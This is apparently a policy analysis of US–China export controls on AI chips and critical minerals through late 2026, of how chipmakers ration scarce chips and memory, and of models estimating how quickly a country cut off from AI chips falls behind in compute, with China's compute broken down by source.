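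A supplier gains no leverage by threatening to withhold goods that the buyer's government already blocks. Offering H200s therefore gave the US much less leverage than Chinese companies' demand for the chips suggested.

### The May 2026 summit and China's draft AI controls

After Trump visited Beijing on May 14 and 15, 2026, the White House announced that China would address American concerns about shortages of rare earths and other critical minerals, including yttrium, scandium, neodymium and indium. Michigan Public's *The aftermath of Trump-Xi summit* (2026) compares the two governments' accounts. China said that its controls were lawful and that it reviewed applications for civilian use. The White House no longer claimed that the controls would end.

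Indium was a new item on the American list. Manufacturers use indium phosphide in the lasers and other optical parts that carry data between AI chips. China has controlled indium exports since February 2025. Over the next 14 months, its indium shipments fell by about two thirds worldwide and by 77% to the United States, according to Aaj News. The American company Coherent, which has 40% of the market for indium phosphide optical parts, was expanding production for AI data centers at the time. An indium shortage could therefore slow the construction of data centers even if they have enough processors.

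On October 16, 2026, China's Ministry of Commerce proposed another type of control, which would require licences to export 23 AI technologies, including some that involve models, agents and computing clusters. According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), a company would need permission to deploy a restricted model overseas but could still serve foreigners through a website, an app or a programming interface. For example, a Chinese company would need a licence to install such a model on servers in Malaysia, but not to let a Malaysian customer use it on servers in China.

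China's draft export rules for AI technology exempt anything already public through open-source releases or research papers, which limits their use as leverage. Many foreign users of Chinese AI run open models on their own computers, and China can't take those back. The commerce ministry said that most AI technology would remain freely exportable and that the rules were partly meant to prevent misuse. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) reports that exporters of the listed technologies must register in advance until a final list takes effect. Registration will show officials who is exporting what, even if China never refuses a licence.

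### When the suspensions ran out

The one-year suspensions were due to end in November 2026. The affiliates rule would have returned automatically, because the BIS notice that suspended it also provided for its return. During Xi's visit to Washington in September, the two governments agreed to extend the truce by only two months, and they issued the necessary orders in November.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) keeps the affiliates rule on hold through January 10, 2027. China extended the pause on its October 2025 controls to the same date, as AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026) reports. Xinhua's *China extends suspension of export controls on 16 U.S. entities* (2026) reports a similar two-month extension of the pause for the entities China listed in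 April 2025, though exporters must still apply for a licence to supply them.

China will now keep its ban on exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States suspended until a slightly different date, January 27, 2027, according to Xinhua's *China continues suspending part of control measures on dual-use items export* (2026). The Ministry of Commerce imposed the ban in December 2024, one day after BIS announced its controls on high-bandwidth memory.

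| Measure | Imposed | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| China's ban on gallium, germanium and antimony for the United States | December 2024 | Suspended until January 27, 2027 |
| China's licences for seven rare earths | April 2025 | In force |
| US licence requirement for the H20 | April 2025 | In force; the US offers licences, but China discourages purchases |
| US restrictions on chip design software | May 2025 | Withdrawn in July 2025 |
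| US affiliates rule | September 2025 | Suspended until January 10, 2027 |
| China's wider rare-earth controls | October 2025 | Suspended until January 10, 2027 |
| China's licences for 23 AI technologies | Proposed October 2026 | Draft; exporters must register |

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19, the day the US rule on remote access to AI chips took effect. China's public summary of the meeting did not mention the truce, rare earths or chip controls, according to AsiaOne's *As Trump basks in summit pomp, China's Xi strengthens his hand* (2026). They expected to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December, where observers thought they might extend the truce.

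American politics had become less favourable to a deal by then. Jensen Huang, perhaps the strongest advocate in Washington of selling AI hardware to China, resigned as Nvidia's chief executive on November 12. The Business Times' *AI chips, rare earths and trade* (2026) reports that members of Congress used the circumstances of his departure to promote three bills to further restrict technology exports. The Democrats, who will control both houses of Congress from January, were already investigating Nvidia's sales to China and the administration's licences for them, according to MLex's *US scrutiny of Nvidia AI chip exports to continue despite Huang's resignation*.

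### Was it wise to bargain with the controls?

Supporters of bargaining can point to the summer of 2025, when the United States offered to restore access to design software and the H20, and China's magnet exports rose fivefold in three months. American car factories needed the magnets immediately, and the United States could easily lift the software restrictions. The timing suggests that the deal helped, though some of the recovery might have happened anyway as Chinese officials worked through a backlog of applications.

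The gain was smaller than it looks because the United States had been able to buy the magnets without a licence until April, and China kept the licensing system that had caused the shortage. Shen Weizhong, a former Chinese diplomat, told Reuters that China had learned to fulfil its promises step by step. Licensing suits that approach because officials can slow approvals again without announcing a new policy.

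Critics argue that trading away security controls defeats the controls' purpose. The critics' best-known example is the H200 chip, but it is a weak one so far because only about 20,000 are known to have reached China. Beijing's policy has kept the number low, and that policy could change.

The critics have stronger evidence in the Entity List. At the July hearing, Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, said that the Commerce Department had added no Chinese companies since October, the longest gap in more than a decade. Reuters had reported a month earlier that the department was holding off on listing more than 100 companies that officials considered security risks, including the AI developer DeepSeek and the memory maker CXMT, to avoid angering Beijing. Those companies could keep buying many American goods without a licence. Kessler defended the department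 by stressing enforcement of the existing list, which does not address the complaint that companies are missing from it.

The November rule on remote access shows that the truce did not stop every new American control. It closed a large gap at a delicate moment in the talks. The scandal at Nvidia and pressure from Congress may have made the administration more willing to tighten rules by then.

A third view is that both governments have learned to retaliate, which makes new controls riskier for whoever imposes them. The clearest support comes from autumn 2025, when China answered the affiliates rule within ten days with a rule on foreign-made goods that closely resembled the American one. The United States suspended the affiliates rule a month later. American officials drafting chip rules now have to consider whether China will withhold minerals, and Chinese officials face the same question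 about American software and aircraft parts when they restrict minerals.

New restrictions do not always bring retaliation, though. China had promised to respond to new American chip restrictions, but five days after the remote access rule took effect, it extended its suspension of the gallium ban. It may be waiting until the January deadline to respond, or it may object less to this rule because it pushes Chinese companies towards domestic chips.

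The fear of retaliation seems to explain more of the record than the other two views. It accounts for the American retreat on the affiliates rule, the delayed listings, and both governments' preference for suspending measures rather than repealing them. A suspended rule does the other side no harm for now, but the government that issued it can bring it back in a day. Companies elsewhere have to plan for that possibility, though they have no part in the talks. A European carmaker that needs Chinese magnets and Nexperia's chips, for example, could lose either one in a dispute over chips it has never bought.

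## Who gets chips when there are not enough for everyone?

In January 2021 carmakers around the world, including Volkswagen, Ford and Toyota, halted assembly lines because they could not get enough chips. Their suppliers were free to sell to them, but the foundries were full and other customers had ordered first. In a shortage like this, the seller usually decides which customers wait.

### How sellers ration

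TSMC has been reluctant to raise prices until demand falls to match its supply. In June 2026 its chief executive, C.C. Wei, told shareholders that the shortage of AI chips would last for years but that TSMC intended to keep prices stable, according to All About Industries. At stable prices, customers want more wafers than TSMC can supply, so it must decide some other way which customers get them.

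When TSMC plans new capacity, it checks its customers' forecasts against other evidence. 박 (2026), in *TSMC "반도체 수요 둔화 징후 전혀 없다"…AI 투자 우려 반박*, reports that it examines cloud companies' finances, capital spending, data center construction and power supply, and has sent a team to the United States to check on the last two. Customers with money, a finished data center and a grid connection can presumably get wafers more easily than those that only have plans.

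Wei says TSMC does not "play favorites among our customers" (Wccftech, *TSMC Is Pouring $56 Billion Into New Fabs*). The research firm SemiAnalysis calls TSMC a kingmaker and says AI companies received clear priority over consumer electronics in 2026. Both could be true if TSMC applies the same tests to everyone and AI companies pass them more easily. *TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight* (Chen, 2026) reports that Nvidia and Apple hold most of the advanced capacity, and that Amazon recently gained more at 3 nanometres by bringing more chip designs to production. SemiAnalysis expects AI to take 86% of TSMC's 3-nanometre output in 2027, partly because phone makers are moving to 2 nanometres.

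Memory makers rely more on long contracts. Micron had signed 16 by June 2026, with four of the largest cloud companies, some medium-sized technology companies and nine smaller automotive suppliers. Lichtenberg (2026), in *How one chip stock reversed the global tech selloff*, describes them as five-year, take-or-pay contracts, which means that customers pay for the agreed volume whether or not they want it. Each contract sets a minimum and a maximum price. The customers have put up $18 billion in cash deposits and $4 billion in letters of credit, against minimum revenue that S&P Global (2026) puts at $100 billion:

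22 ÷ 100 = 22%

On average, then, a customer backs each dollar of guaranteed purchases with 22 cents, some of it years before delivery, which favours large buyers.

Samsung signed five-year agreements with five data center customers and by July was close to signing five more (Wang, 2026, *Samsung signs five-year memory deals as chip shortage stretches to 2028*). SK Hynix has 14 such customers, whose contracts cover more than half of its capacity for 2027 and 2028, and it intends to use the rest flexibly to adjust to the market (박, 2026, *SK하이닉스 "2029년까지 D램·HBM 물량 사실상 완판*). Not all of the rest is open to new customers, because SK Hynix describes itself as effectively sold out through 2029 when it counts purchases still under negotiation. It has also already settled HBM volumes and prices for 2027 (권 and 박, 2026, *SK하이닉스 "2029년까지 D램·HBM 완판…5년 넘는 계약도 요청"*).

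Nvidia seems to use more discretion. In February 2024 its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that the company tried to allocate chips fairly and saw no point in sending them to data centers that were not ready. Large cloud companies see Nvidia's plans early and can order early. Personal access may also help. Larry Ellison, the chairman of Oracle, told analysts later that year that he and Elon Musk had taken Huang to dinner and begged him to take more of their money.

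### Why carmakers went to the back of the queue

When the pandemic closed showrooms in the spring of 2020, carmakers cut their chip orders, and foundries gave the capacity to companies that made laptops, phones and game consoles. Car sales recovered quickly. Carmakers later told Taiwanese officials that they had underestimated the rebound, according to Gulf Times' *Taiwan chipmakers vow best effort to ease global auto chip shortage*. By the time the carmakers reordered, other customers had taken the capacity, and a new batch of chips takes months to make.

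Carmakers had little influence over TSMC, which earned only about 3% of its revenue from automotive chips in 2020. Most of them also had no contract with it. They bought parts from companies such as Bosch, which bought chips from companies such as NXP, which hired TSMC to make some of them. Many of these chips were made with older processes, and foundries had little reason to build new plants for those. In early 2021, a winter storm in Texas and a fire at a Renesas plant in Japan reduced supply further.

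In September 2021 the consultancy AlixPartners forecast that the shortage would reduce carmakers' output by 7.7 million vehicles and their revenue by $210 billion that year. S&P Global Mobility later put the loss at more than 9.5 million vehicles in 2021 and another 3 million in 2022. Such estimates depend on how many cars people would otherwise have bought, but even the lower estimate for 2021 is roughly a tenth of a normal year's production.

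### Berlin's letter and Washington's questionnaire

In January 2021, Germany's economy minister, Peter Altmaier, wrote to his Taiwanese counterpart, Wang Mei-hua, asking her to stress to TSMC how much German carmakers needed additional capacity (Autoblog, 2021). Germany's representative in Taipei handed Wang the letter on January 27. At that meeting, Wang said she hoped Germany could help Taiwan get COVID-19 vaccines "within the feasible range", according to Kao and Blanchard of Reuters. The German company BioNTech had developed one of the main vaccines, and Taiwan didn't expect its first doses until March.

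There is no sign that Wang made either chips or vaccines conditional on the other, although this looks like an offer to trade them. Her ministry had already asked chipmakers to "provide full assistance", as NDTV (2021) reported, and they had promised to help. Neither minister controlled what the other wanted. Altmaier's ministry had no authority over vaccine distribution, as GPPi (2021), a Berlin think tank, points out, and Wang could only urge TSMC to make more car chips. Some Taiwanese critics opposed giving Germany any priority because it did not support Taiwan diplomatically.

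TSMC called car chips its top priority and raised its output of microcontrollers, the small processors carmakers lacked most, by about 60% in 2021. The shortage still continued into 2022. In July 2021, TSMC and Foxconn bought 10 million doses of BioNTech's vaccine for Taiwan through a Chinese distributor, but no public evidence connects the purchase to the German request.

In September 2021 the US Commerce Department sent chipmakers and their customers a questionnaire about inventories, backlogs, delivery times and the largest buyers of each product. Answers were voluntary, but Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo warned that she would use compulsory powers if companies refused. Officials had in mind the Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era law that lets the president direct parts of private industry. South Korean and Taiwanese companies worried about exposing their customers' secrets, and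 TSMC said it withheld data on individual customers.

More than 150 companies and other organisations responded, and the department never used the act to force the rest to respond. The responses showed that the typical buyer's stock of important chips had fallen from 40 days' supply in 2019 to less than five days' in 2021, so a short interruption at a foreign plant could stop an American factory. They also gave the US government a rare view of who depended on whom, knowledge of a kind that Farrell and Newman consider a source of power.

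### Packaging and GPUs from 2023

ChatGPT's success produced a different shortage. In September 2023 TSMC's chairman, Mark Liu, said the problem was CoWoS packaging rather than the processors, and that TSMC could meet about 80% of its customers' needs. Late that year, analysts at the bank UBS put the wait for an H100 at 8 to 11 months. The wait fell to 3 or 4 months by February 2024. Some buyers had paid resellers more than $40,000 for a single chip.

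The research firm Omdia estimated that Meta and Microsoft each bought about 150,000 H100s in 2023. The British government was reportedly negotiating for up to 5,000 chips for a national research programme. Britain faced no export restriction, but it was a much smaller customer than either company.

GPU renters came under pressure again in early 2026, when the hourly rental price rose by about 30%. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) considers OpenAI and Anthropic the most likely cause. Together they used perhaps 15–20% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025, and Anthropic has since agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, about 300,000 H100 equivalents. If the two companies' compute keeps growing a third faster than the world's, their share will double in about two and a half years, leaving other renters to bid for the rest.

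### The memory shortage of 2025 and 2026

The present shortage is in DRAM, the working memory of phones, computers and servers. The high-bandwidth memory (HBM) used in AI chips is made of stacked DRAM, but a gigabyte of it takes roughly three times as much wafer capacity as a gigabyte of ordinary DRAM. Moving wafers to HBM therefore takes more memory from the rest of the market than it adds to AI chips.

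In the third quarter of 2026, DRAM revenue was 369% higher than a year earlier, while shipments were only about 4% higher, according to figures from Counterpoint in TechRadar's *Memory price skyrockets*. The average price therefore rose to about:

4.69 ÷ 1.04 ≈ 4.5 times its old level

Part of that increase may reflect a shift towards more expensive kinds of memory. Prices rose more slowly in the fourth quarter, but supply is still getting tighter. Han (2026), in *DRAM price gains fall short as supply shrinks up to 50%*, cites industry sources who expect supply from the leading makers to shrink by 30% to 50% for two or three quarters. If factories are running normally, this may be the drop in supply left for customers without long-term contracts. Such contracts cover up to 70% of capacity at the makers that have committed the most, according to Han's *Memory giants lock in up to 70% of capacity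 under long-term deals* (2026).

Forecasts of when the shortage will end keep changing. Micron expects supply to tighten further in 2027 and 2028, according to Evertiq's *Memory boom* (2026), and SK Hynix expects the shortage to last through 2030, according to Nam's *SK hynix logs record Q3 operating profit of $62.8 bil* (2026). Both companies benefit when customers believe these forecasts and sign long contracts.

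Chipmakers have supplied data centers first and consumers last. In December 2025 Micron announced that it would close Crucial, its consumer memory brand. Burke, Williams and Thang (2026), in *Memory Companies Have Destroyed the Consumer Market*, found that the price of a common 32-gigabyte PC memory kit had risen 363% in a year. They also quote a forecast from the research firm IDC that smartphone shipments will fall 16.7% in 2026 while the average price rises 27.6%, to $581. Shipments have probably fallen most in poorer countries, where more people buy cheap phones, because memory is a larger share of a cheap phone's cost.

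AI companies are short of memory too. SK Hynix's customers have asked for more than twice as much HBM as it can supply, and some are considering stacks of eight memory dies instead of twelve, which would leave each AI chip with less memory. Expensive memory may also change how countries depend on foreign suppliers. Burke and colleagues note that Amazon expects more customers to consider its cloud because buying their own hardware costs so much. An organisation that rents instead of buying gives up the protection that installed chips offer if supply is cut off.

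### How a government can move up the queue

The Defense Production Act gives the American government the most direct way to put some chip buyers ahead of others. An official attaches a rating to a purchase order that serves national defense, which the law defines broadly enough to include some civilian infrastructure. The supplier must normally accept the order and schedule it ahead of unrated ones. It must also pass the rating on to its own suppliers, so that a missing component does not delay the finished product. Orders rated DX take precedence over those with the ordinary rating, DO. The act protects the supplier from lawsuits by customers whose orders are delayed as a result.

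The Pentagon places about 300,000 rated orders a year, mostly for routine military purchases. Individual ratings are rarely public, so it is hard to tell how many AI chips it has obtained this way. Congress has to renew the main priority power from time to time, although the military can fall back on some permanent laws.

A priority rating binds companies only where American law applies. It could move an order to the front of the queue at Micron's plants in Idaho or TSMC's in Arizona, but not at TSMC's plants in Taiwan. Most processors made in Arizona still have to be packaged in Taiwan. The Pentagon has agreements with Japan, the Netherlands, South Korea and other allies under which companies there can volunteer to give its orders priority.

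The European Chips Act of 2023 gives the European Commission a similar power once EU governments have declared a supply crisis. The EU did not declare one when Nexperia's chips ran short in 2025. The power applies mainly to plants that accepted the duty in return for public aid or special legal status. TSMC accepted it for the plant it is building in Dresden, but that plant will make chips for cars and industrial equipment, not advanced AI processors. In return for Japanese subsidies, TSMC also agreed to raise production at its Kumamoto plant when supply is tight. Like the Dresden plant, Kumamoto is for older kinds of chips.

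A government can also make exporters serve domestic customers first. The best-known proposal is the Guaranteeing Access and Innovation for National Artificial Intelligence (GAIN AI) Act, sponsored by Senators Jim Banks and Elizabeth Warren. According to Mondaq, companies seeking licences to export advanced chips would have to certify that they had offered the chips to American buyers first, had no backlog of American orders, and did not expect the export to create one. If American customers are always waiting for chips, the backlog condition could amount to a ban on any sale that needs a licence.

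Amazon and Microsoft, which would have been among the first customers served, supported the GAIN AI Act. Nvidia replied that it never deprived American customers to serve foreign ones. CSIS's *The GAIN AI Act Will Undermine the Global Competitiveness* objected that the bill also covered older chips and would revive features of the AI Diffusion Rule. David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, urged Republican senators to drop the bill because the administration wanted American chips to dominate foreign markets, according to Akin Gump's *White House Pushes Back on GAIN AI Act*.

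The Senate passed the GAIN bill in October 2025 as part of the annual defense act, but the House's version did not include it. Nextgov/FCW's *Bill prioritizing American customers for AI chips not expected to make it* (2025) predicted that negotiators would leave it out, and they did. A month later, BIS included a narrower version of the idea in its rule on H200 sales to China. By July 2026, Congress was focusing on other chip bills. *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026), from Senator Banks's office, names three that are likely to join the Senate's next defense act, and GAIN is not among them.

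### What regulators have found about Nvidia

Competition authorities have asked whether Nvidia uses scarce chips to reward loyal customers. Nvidia has told investors that regulators in the United States, the European Union, Britain, China and South Korea asked for information on subjects including its "efforts to allocate supply". French officials searched its offices in September 2023. In 2024 the US Justice Department was reportedly examining whether customers got better prices and earlier deliveries if they bought only Nvidia's technology or bought its complete systems.

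There is little public evidence on whether Nvidia delays orders from customers who talk to its competitors. Jonathan Ross, then head of the rival chip designer Groq, said in 2024 that customers feared this would happen if Nvidia found out. He had an obvious interest in saying so, but customers with that fear would be unlikely to complain publicly. Nvidia says that it wins on merit and that customers can buy whatever they like.

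No authority appears to have publicly found that Nvidia allocated its chips unlawfully. In September 2025, China's market regulator announced a preliminary finding that Nvidia had broken competition law, but it concerned Nvidia's 2020 purchase of the networking company Mellanox. China had approved the purchase with conditions, including that Nvidia keep supplying Chinese customers on fair terms, and American export controls later blocked some of those sales. The regulator did not say which condition Nvidia had broken.

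Favouritism is difficult to prove in a shortage because a punished customer and an unlucky one both receive their chips late. GAO had the same difficulty with Japanese equipment makers in 1991. Even a successful case would probably take years, and by then newer chips would have replaced the ones in dispute.

### Does a shortage strengthen the supplier?

A supplier risks less by turning a customer away when others are waiting. Suppose a memory maker refuses a $1 billion order at the 84.6% gross margin that Micron (2026) reported for the quarter ending in May. It loses at least $846 million of profit if nobody else wants the chips, but only $50 million if another customer buys them at 95% of the price. Higher margins increase the loss when there is no replacement buyer. At the 37.7% margin of a year earlier, that loss would have been $377 million.

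Micron could choose those customers from almost any sector because its gross margins varied little, from 79% on memory for cars and embedded devices to 87% on memory for phones and PCs. TSMC also seems to have had a choice of customers, since others soon replaced Huawei after TSMC lost its business in 2020.

Buyers now have fewer alternative suppliers. A company that lost SK Hynix would find much of Samsung's and Micron's output already under contract.

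This argument is weaker for the largest customers. TSMC could not easily replace Nvidia, and Micron accepted maximum prices partly because its biggest customers pushed back. Long contracts also limit a company's freedom to drop a buyer, though they usually excuse a seller whose government forbids delivery. A shortage therefore increases a government's power over small foreign buyers more than it increases a chipmaker's power over Amazon.

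Some small buyers, however, are so far back in the queue that they receive almost nothing, so they would lose little if they were cut off. A shortage can also make a supplier's promise of chips less believable, because a country that makes a concession may still get nothing if the supplier has no chips to spare. In the earlier condition for a successful threat, d rises along with p. In the German case, even a friendly government and a willing TSMC needed many months to produce more car chips.

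There is fairly good evidence that a supplier loses less by refusing a buyer during a shortage, but only weak evidence that shortages win political concessions. Taiwan had chips that Germany badly wanted in 2021 and got no visible concession in return, though it never threatened to withhold them. Over several years, a shortage may even reduce the established suppliers' leverage, because buyers turned away by the three leading memory makers have good reason to try China's CXMT, which is already gaining market share.

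## How much AI compute does a country lose when it is cut off, and how fast?

A country cut off from new AI chips keeps the ones it has, but some fail each year while other countries keep adding more. At present, it falls behind much more from other countries' additions than from its own chip failures.

### A simple model

One equation covers both losses:

stock next year = stock this year × (1 − d) + new chips

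If 9% of a country's AI chips fail or retire each year and no new ones arrive, 100 units of compute become 91 after one year and about 83 after two. If everyone else's compute triples each year, the ratio of the country's compute to theirs falls to about 30% of its starting value after one year (0.91 ÷ 3) and about 9% after two.

The 9% figure comes from Meta's 2024 training run and is probably too high, though a country without spare parts might do worse. Nobody seems to have published a measured rate of permanent failures. Epoch AI does not subtract retired chips from its totals, because old chips make up so little of a fast-growing stock.

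The world's AI compute has grown about 3.3-fold a year on average since 2022, but growth was probably slower in 2026. By the end of 2025, designers had sold AI chips equivalent to about 20 million Nvidia H100s. Epoch AI expects Nvidia to produce the equivalent of another 23 million in 2026, and Google, Amazon and other designers may add about 7 million. That would bring the total to about 50 million, or 2.5 times the level of a year earlier.

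For a complete cut-off, with g as the world's yearly growth factor:

relative position after t years = ((1 − d) ÷ g)^t

With d = 9% and g = 2.5, the country falls to 36% of its starting position after one year and 13% after two. With g = 3.3, it falls to 28% and then 8%. The failure rate, d, has less effect than g. With g = 2.5, a country whose chips never failed would still fall to 40% in the first year, and one that lost a quarter of its chips that year would fall to 30%.

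A constant failure rate may be misleading over a longer embargo. Suppose instead that every chip works for exactly four years, and that the stock had been growing 2.5-fold a year before the cut-off. About 4% of the chips would be more than three years old at the cut-off, so the country would lose 4% of its stock by the end of the first year, 14% by the end of the second, 38% by the end of the third and all of it by the end of the fourth. Real chips don't all fail at the same age, and owners often retire working chips because newer ones do more with the same electricity. A country that couldn't buy newer chips would keep the old ones running. Still, most of its chips would be about the same age, so its losses could accelerate after several years of small losses.

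### When some chips still arrive

Few embargoes are complete. Let f be the fraction of normal deliveries that still gets through, where "normal" means enough to keep pace with the rest of the world. The equation then becomes:

relative position after t years = f + (1 − f) × ((1 − d) ÷ g)^t

The last term shrinks quickly, so the country's relative position settles at f. If smugglers can replace a tenth of the lost supply, the country ends up with about a tenth of the compute it would otherwise have had. In the table, the country starts with 100 units, d is 9% and g is 2.5, and the percentages show its relative position.

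| What still arrives | After one year | After two years | After three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 91 (36%) | 83 (13%) | 75 (5%) |
| Domestic chips: 10 units in the first year, doubling yearly | 101 (40%) | 112 (18%) | 142 (9%) |
| Smuggled chips: 10% of normal deliveries | 107 (43%) | 137 (22%) | 224 (14%) |
| Half of normal deliveries | 171 (68%) | 354 (57%) | 819 (52%) |

A domestic industry that doubles its output every year still falls behind in this table, because the world's compute more than doubles each year. The figures in the smuggling row depend on smuggling growing as fast as the world market, which gets harder as volumes rise.

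Stockpiles can delay the loss. Chinese companies accumulated about 13 million stacks of HBM in late 2024, before American controls on it took effect. Epoch AI expects Huawei to use up the last of its share in 2026. The controls therefore took well over a year to fully affect Huawei's production.

### Why training suffers before everyday use

A country that is cut off can keep running its finished AI models on the chips it already has. If it loses 9% of those chips, it can still serve about 91% as many requests as before, and better software may make up the difference.

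Developers who want to match the world's best models need more compute every year. The largest known data center had about 80,000 H100e in August 2024 and 690,000 in March 2026, according to Epoch AI, and the record has since passed one million. That is growth of roughly 3.3-fold a year. Suppose the largest training runs grow at the same rate, and that a country could match one in three months on the day its supply stopped. A year later, matching the new leader would take:

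3 months × 3.3 ÷ 0.91 ≈ 11 months

After two years it would take more than three years, by which time the result would be obsolete.

Running a model, or inference, is also possible on weaker hardware, because a provider can spread its users over many separate servers, whereas a large training run needs thousands of chips that constantly exchange data. Inference often depends more on memory bandwidth than on arithmetic, and Chinese buyers have had better access to bandwidth. They legally bought about 1.5 million Nvidia H20s, which ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, counts as only 224,000 H100e. But each H20 moves data at 4,000 gigabytes a second, compared with 3,350 for an H100, so in memory bandwidth the same chips equal almost 1.8 million H100s.

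Growing demand limits this protection. Suppose a provider is using half its capacity when supply stops, its traffic doubles each year, and it loses 9% of its chips annually. It would run out of capacity in about ten and a half months. It could then take chips away from its developers, which would protect its users for longer but delay its next model further.

### China's compute by source

China is the best real case because the United States has restricted its supply for four years and researchers have tried hard to measure the result, though the withholding has been only partial. ChinaTalk estimates how much compute Chinese companies could use around the end of 2025 by adding up four sources.

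| Source | Median estimate, H100e | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Legal imports | 0.46 million | 0.40–0.57 million |
| Smuggled chips | 0.45 million | 0.19–1.3 million |
| Chinese chips | 0.90 million | 0.56–1.1 million |
| Rented abroad | 1.03 million | 0.6–1.8 million |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8–4.8 million |

A companion analysis, which worked backwards from the compute Chinese companies would need to train and serve their models, also reached 2.8 million. Its author warned that both estimates could be wrong in ways that happen to cancel out (ChinaTalk).

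Without the rented chips, China's total is about 1.8 million H100e. OpenAI alone was using about 1.7 million, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don’t use most AI compute*. China's stock is divided among ByteDance, Alibaba, Tencent, DeepSeek and many other companies, so no Chinese developer has close to as much compute as OpenAI.

The category of Chinese chips overstates China's independence. Many of Huawei's Ascend 910C processors contain dies from TSMC and memory from South Korea.

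### Counting smuggled chips

Epoch AI estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100e into China through 2025, with a median of 660,000. Its range overlaps almost completely with ChinaTalk's, but its median is higher, mainly because Epoch AI assumes that more of the smuggled chips were recent models.

Epoch AI combined two calculations. One starts with indictments and press investigations from outside China, which allege that about 282,000 H100e were diverted. Epoch AI discounts this figure for false or exaggerated claims, then adds an allowance for undetected smuggling. Its central assumption is that outsiders detect about a quarter of all smuggling, but the share could be as low as 10% or well above half. This calculation gives a median estimate of 530,000 H100e.

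The other estimate starts with the grey market inside China, where selling the chips is legal. It multiplies the number of sellers, probably between 38 and 150 in 2024, by the number of chips each sells in a year, which could be from about 200 to 12,000. With an allowance added for chips that users import without a dealer, the median estimate is 700,000 chips.

Two cases account for almost 90% of the alleged diversions. In the larger one, American prosecutors say that employees of the server maker Supermicro sent $2.5 billion of servers to a front company that passed many of them on to China. The indictment traces only $510 million of them to China.

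The other case is Megaspeed, the Singapore company that the United States put on its Entity List in November 2026. The US Justice Department is leading a criminal investigation of the company, and Nvidia stopped selling to it in June 2025, according to Evertiq's *US confirms criminal export control investigation into Megaspeed* (2026). Nvidia audited Megaspeed in late 2025 and could not find about 50,000 of at least 136,000 chips. Nvidia later said it had found "substantially" all of them in other warehouses, according to Grunewald's *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* (2026). Megaspeed denies smuggling. If Nvidia is right, the alleged total falls by more than a third. Epoch AI's model already allows for the possibility that none of these chips reached China, so its median would fall by less.

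However, Grunewald also cites a report that one intermediary helped move about 240,000 banned Nvidia chips into China, though some of these may already be counted in the known cases. The true number is therefore more likely to be hundreds of thousands of H100e than tens of thousands, but a more precise figure would not be meaningful.

Smuggled compute probably rose from about 159,000 H100 equivalents in 2024 to 480,000 in 2025. That threefold increase kept up with the growth of the world's compute. The increase may not have continued in 2026, because investigators broke up several large operations. Smuggled chips can cost 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price, and their owners cannot ask Nvidia for repairs.

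### Renting abroad

Rented chips may be China's largest source of compute, and they are the hardest to count. King (2026), in *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, estimates that Chinese customers rent between about 670,000 and 9 million H100e, and thinks the true figure is probably close to the minimum. She gets the minimum by adding up reported deals. For the maximum, she starts with the 20 million H100e sold by the end of 2025 and subtracts chips that belong to companies without a cloud business, chips in China and chips that leading American developers use, which leaves those that Chinese customers could in theory rent.

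Some individual deals are large. The Carnegie Endowment (2026), a Washington think tank, reports that Tencent agreed to pay $1.2 billion for access to 15,000 Nvidia B200s in Japan. ByteDance planned to use 36,000 B200s in Malaysia, according to The Online Citizen's *ByteDance deploying 36,000 Nvidia B200 chips in Malaysia* (2026). A B200 counts as about 2.3 H100e, so the two deals come to:

(15,000 + 36,000) × 2.27 ≈ 116,000 H100e

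Chinese companies seem able to use rented chips overseas for large training runs. Tom's Hardware's *China’s top AI firms shift model training overseas to access Nvidia GPUs* relays a *Financial Times* report that Alibaba and ByteDance train models in South-east Asia. They can then run the finished models on Chinese chips at home. ChinaTalk doubts that rented chips can be used for large training runs, because of the delay in sending data over long distances, but during training most of the data travels between chips in the same building, so the distance to Beijing hardly matters.

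This arrangement gives Chinese developers the newest Nvidia chips for the work that needs them most, but exposes that work to a sudden cut-off. ByteDance's Malaysian plan is more than 100 times the size threshold at which the American rule of November 2026 requires a licence. Many rental contracts run five to seven years, according to Carnegie, but operators need licences by February 2027 to keep serving large Chinese customers. If all of them had to stop serving those customers, China would lose more than a third of the compute in ChinaTalk's estimate within months, faster than any failure rate or ban on new chips could reduce it.

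### What Huawei can make

Huawei will make about 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, and Nvidia about 5.9 million. The gap in compute is far larger because Nvidia's chips are much faster. Epoch AI estimates 880,000 H100 equivalents for Huawei and 23 million for Nvidia, which puts Huawei's compute at just under 4% of Nvidia's. The top of Epoch AI's range is 6%.

SMIC, which makes most of Huawei's newer processors, is part of the problem. Its best process in mass production fits 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, about half as many as TSMC's process for Nvidia's Rubin. Without EUV machines, SMIC will probably not get beyond the equivalent of 5 nanometres this decade.

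SMIC also has trouble making large dies without defects. Epoch AI illustrates this with a Huawei phone processor of 137 square millimetres. If 70% of those dies work, the share of larger dies that work at the same density of defects is:

0.7^(area ÷ 137)

That gives a yield of 35% for a die of 400 square millimetres and 18% for one of 665. Actual yields may be higher, because chipmakers can rescue some faulty dies by switching off the broken parts. Huawei reduced its dies from roughly 665 to 400 square millimetres between the Ascend 910C and the Ascend 950, probably to improve yields. The Ascend 950 has about half the arithmetic performance of an H100, which Nvidia began shipping in 2022.

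In 2026, however, memory supply limits Huawei's chip output more than SMIC's manufacturing capacity does. Epoch AI expects half of the year's chips to use ordinary memory with lower bandwidth. Only about 240,000 will use Chinese-made HBM. The rest, which provide roughly 40% of Huawei's compute for the year, depend on foreign HBM that Huawei stockpiled or smuggled.

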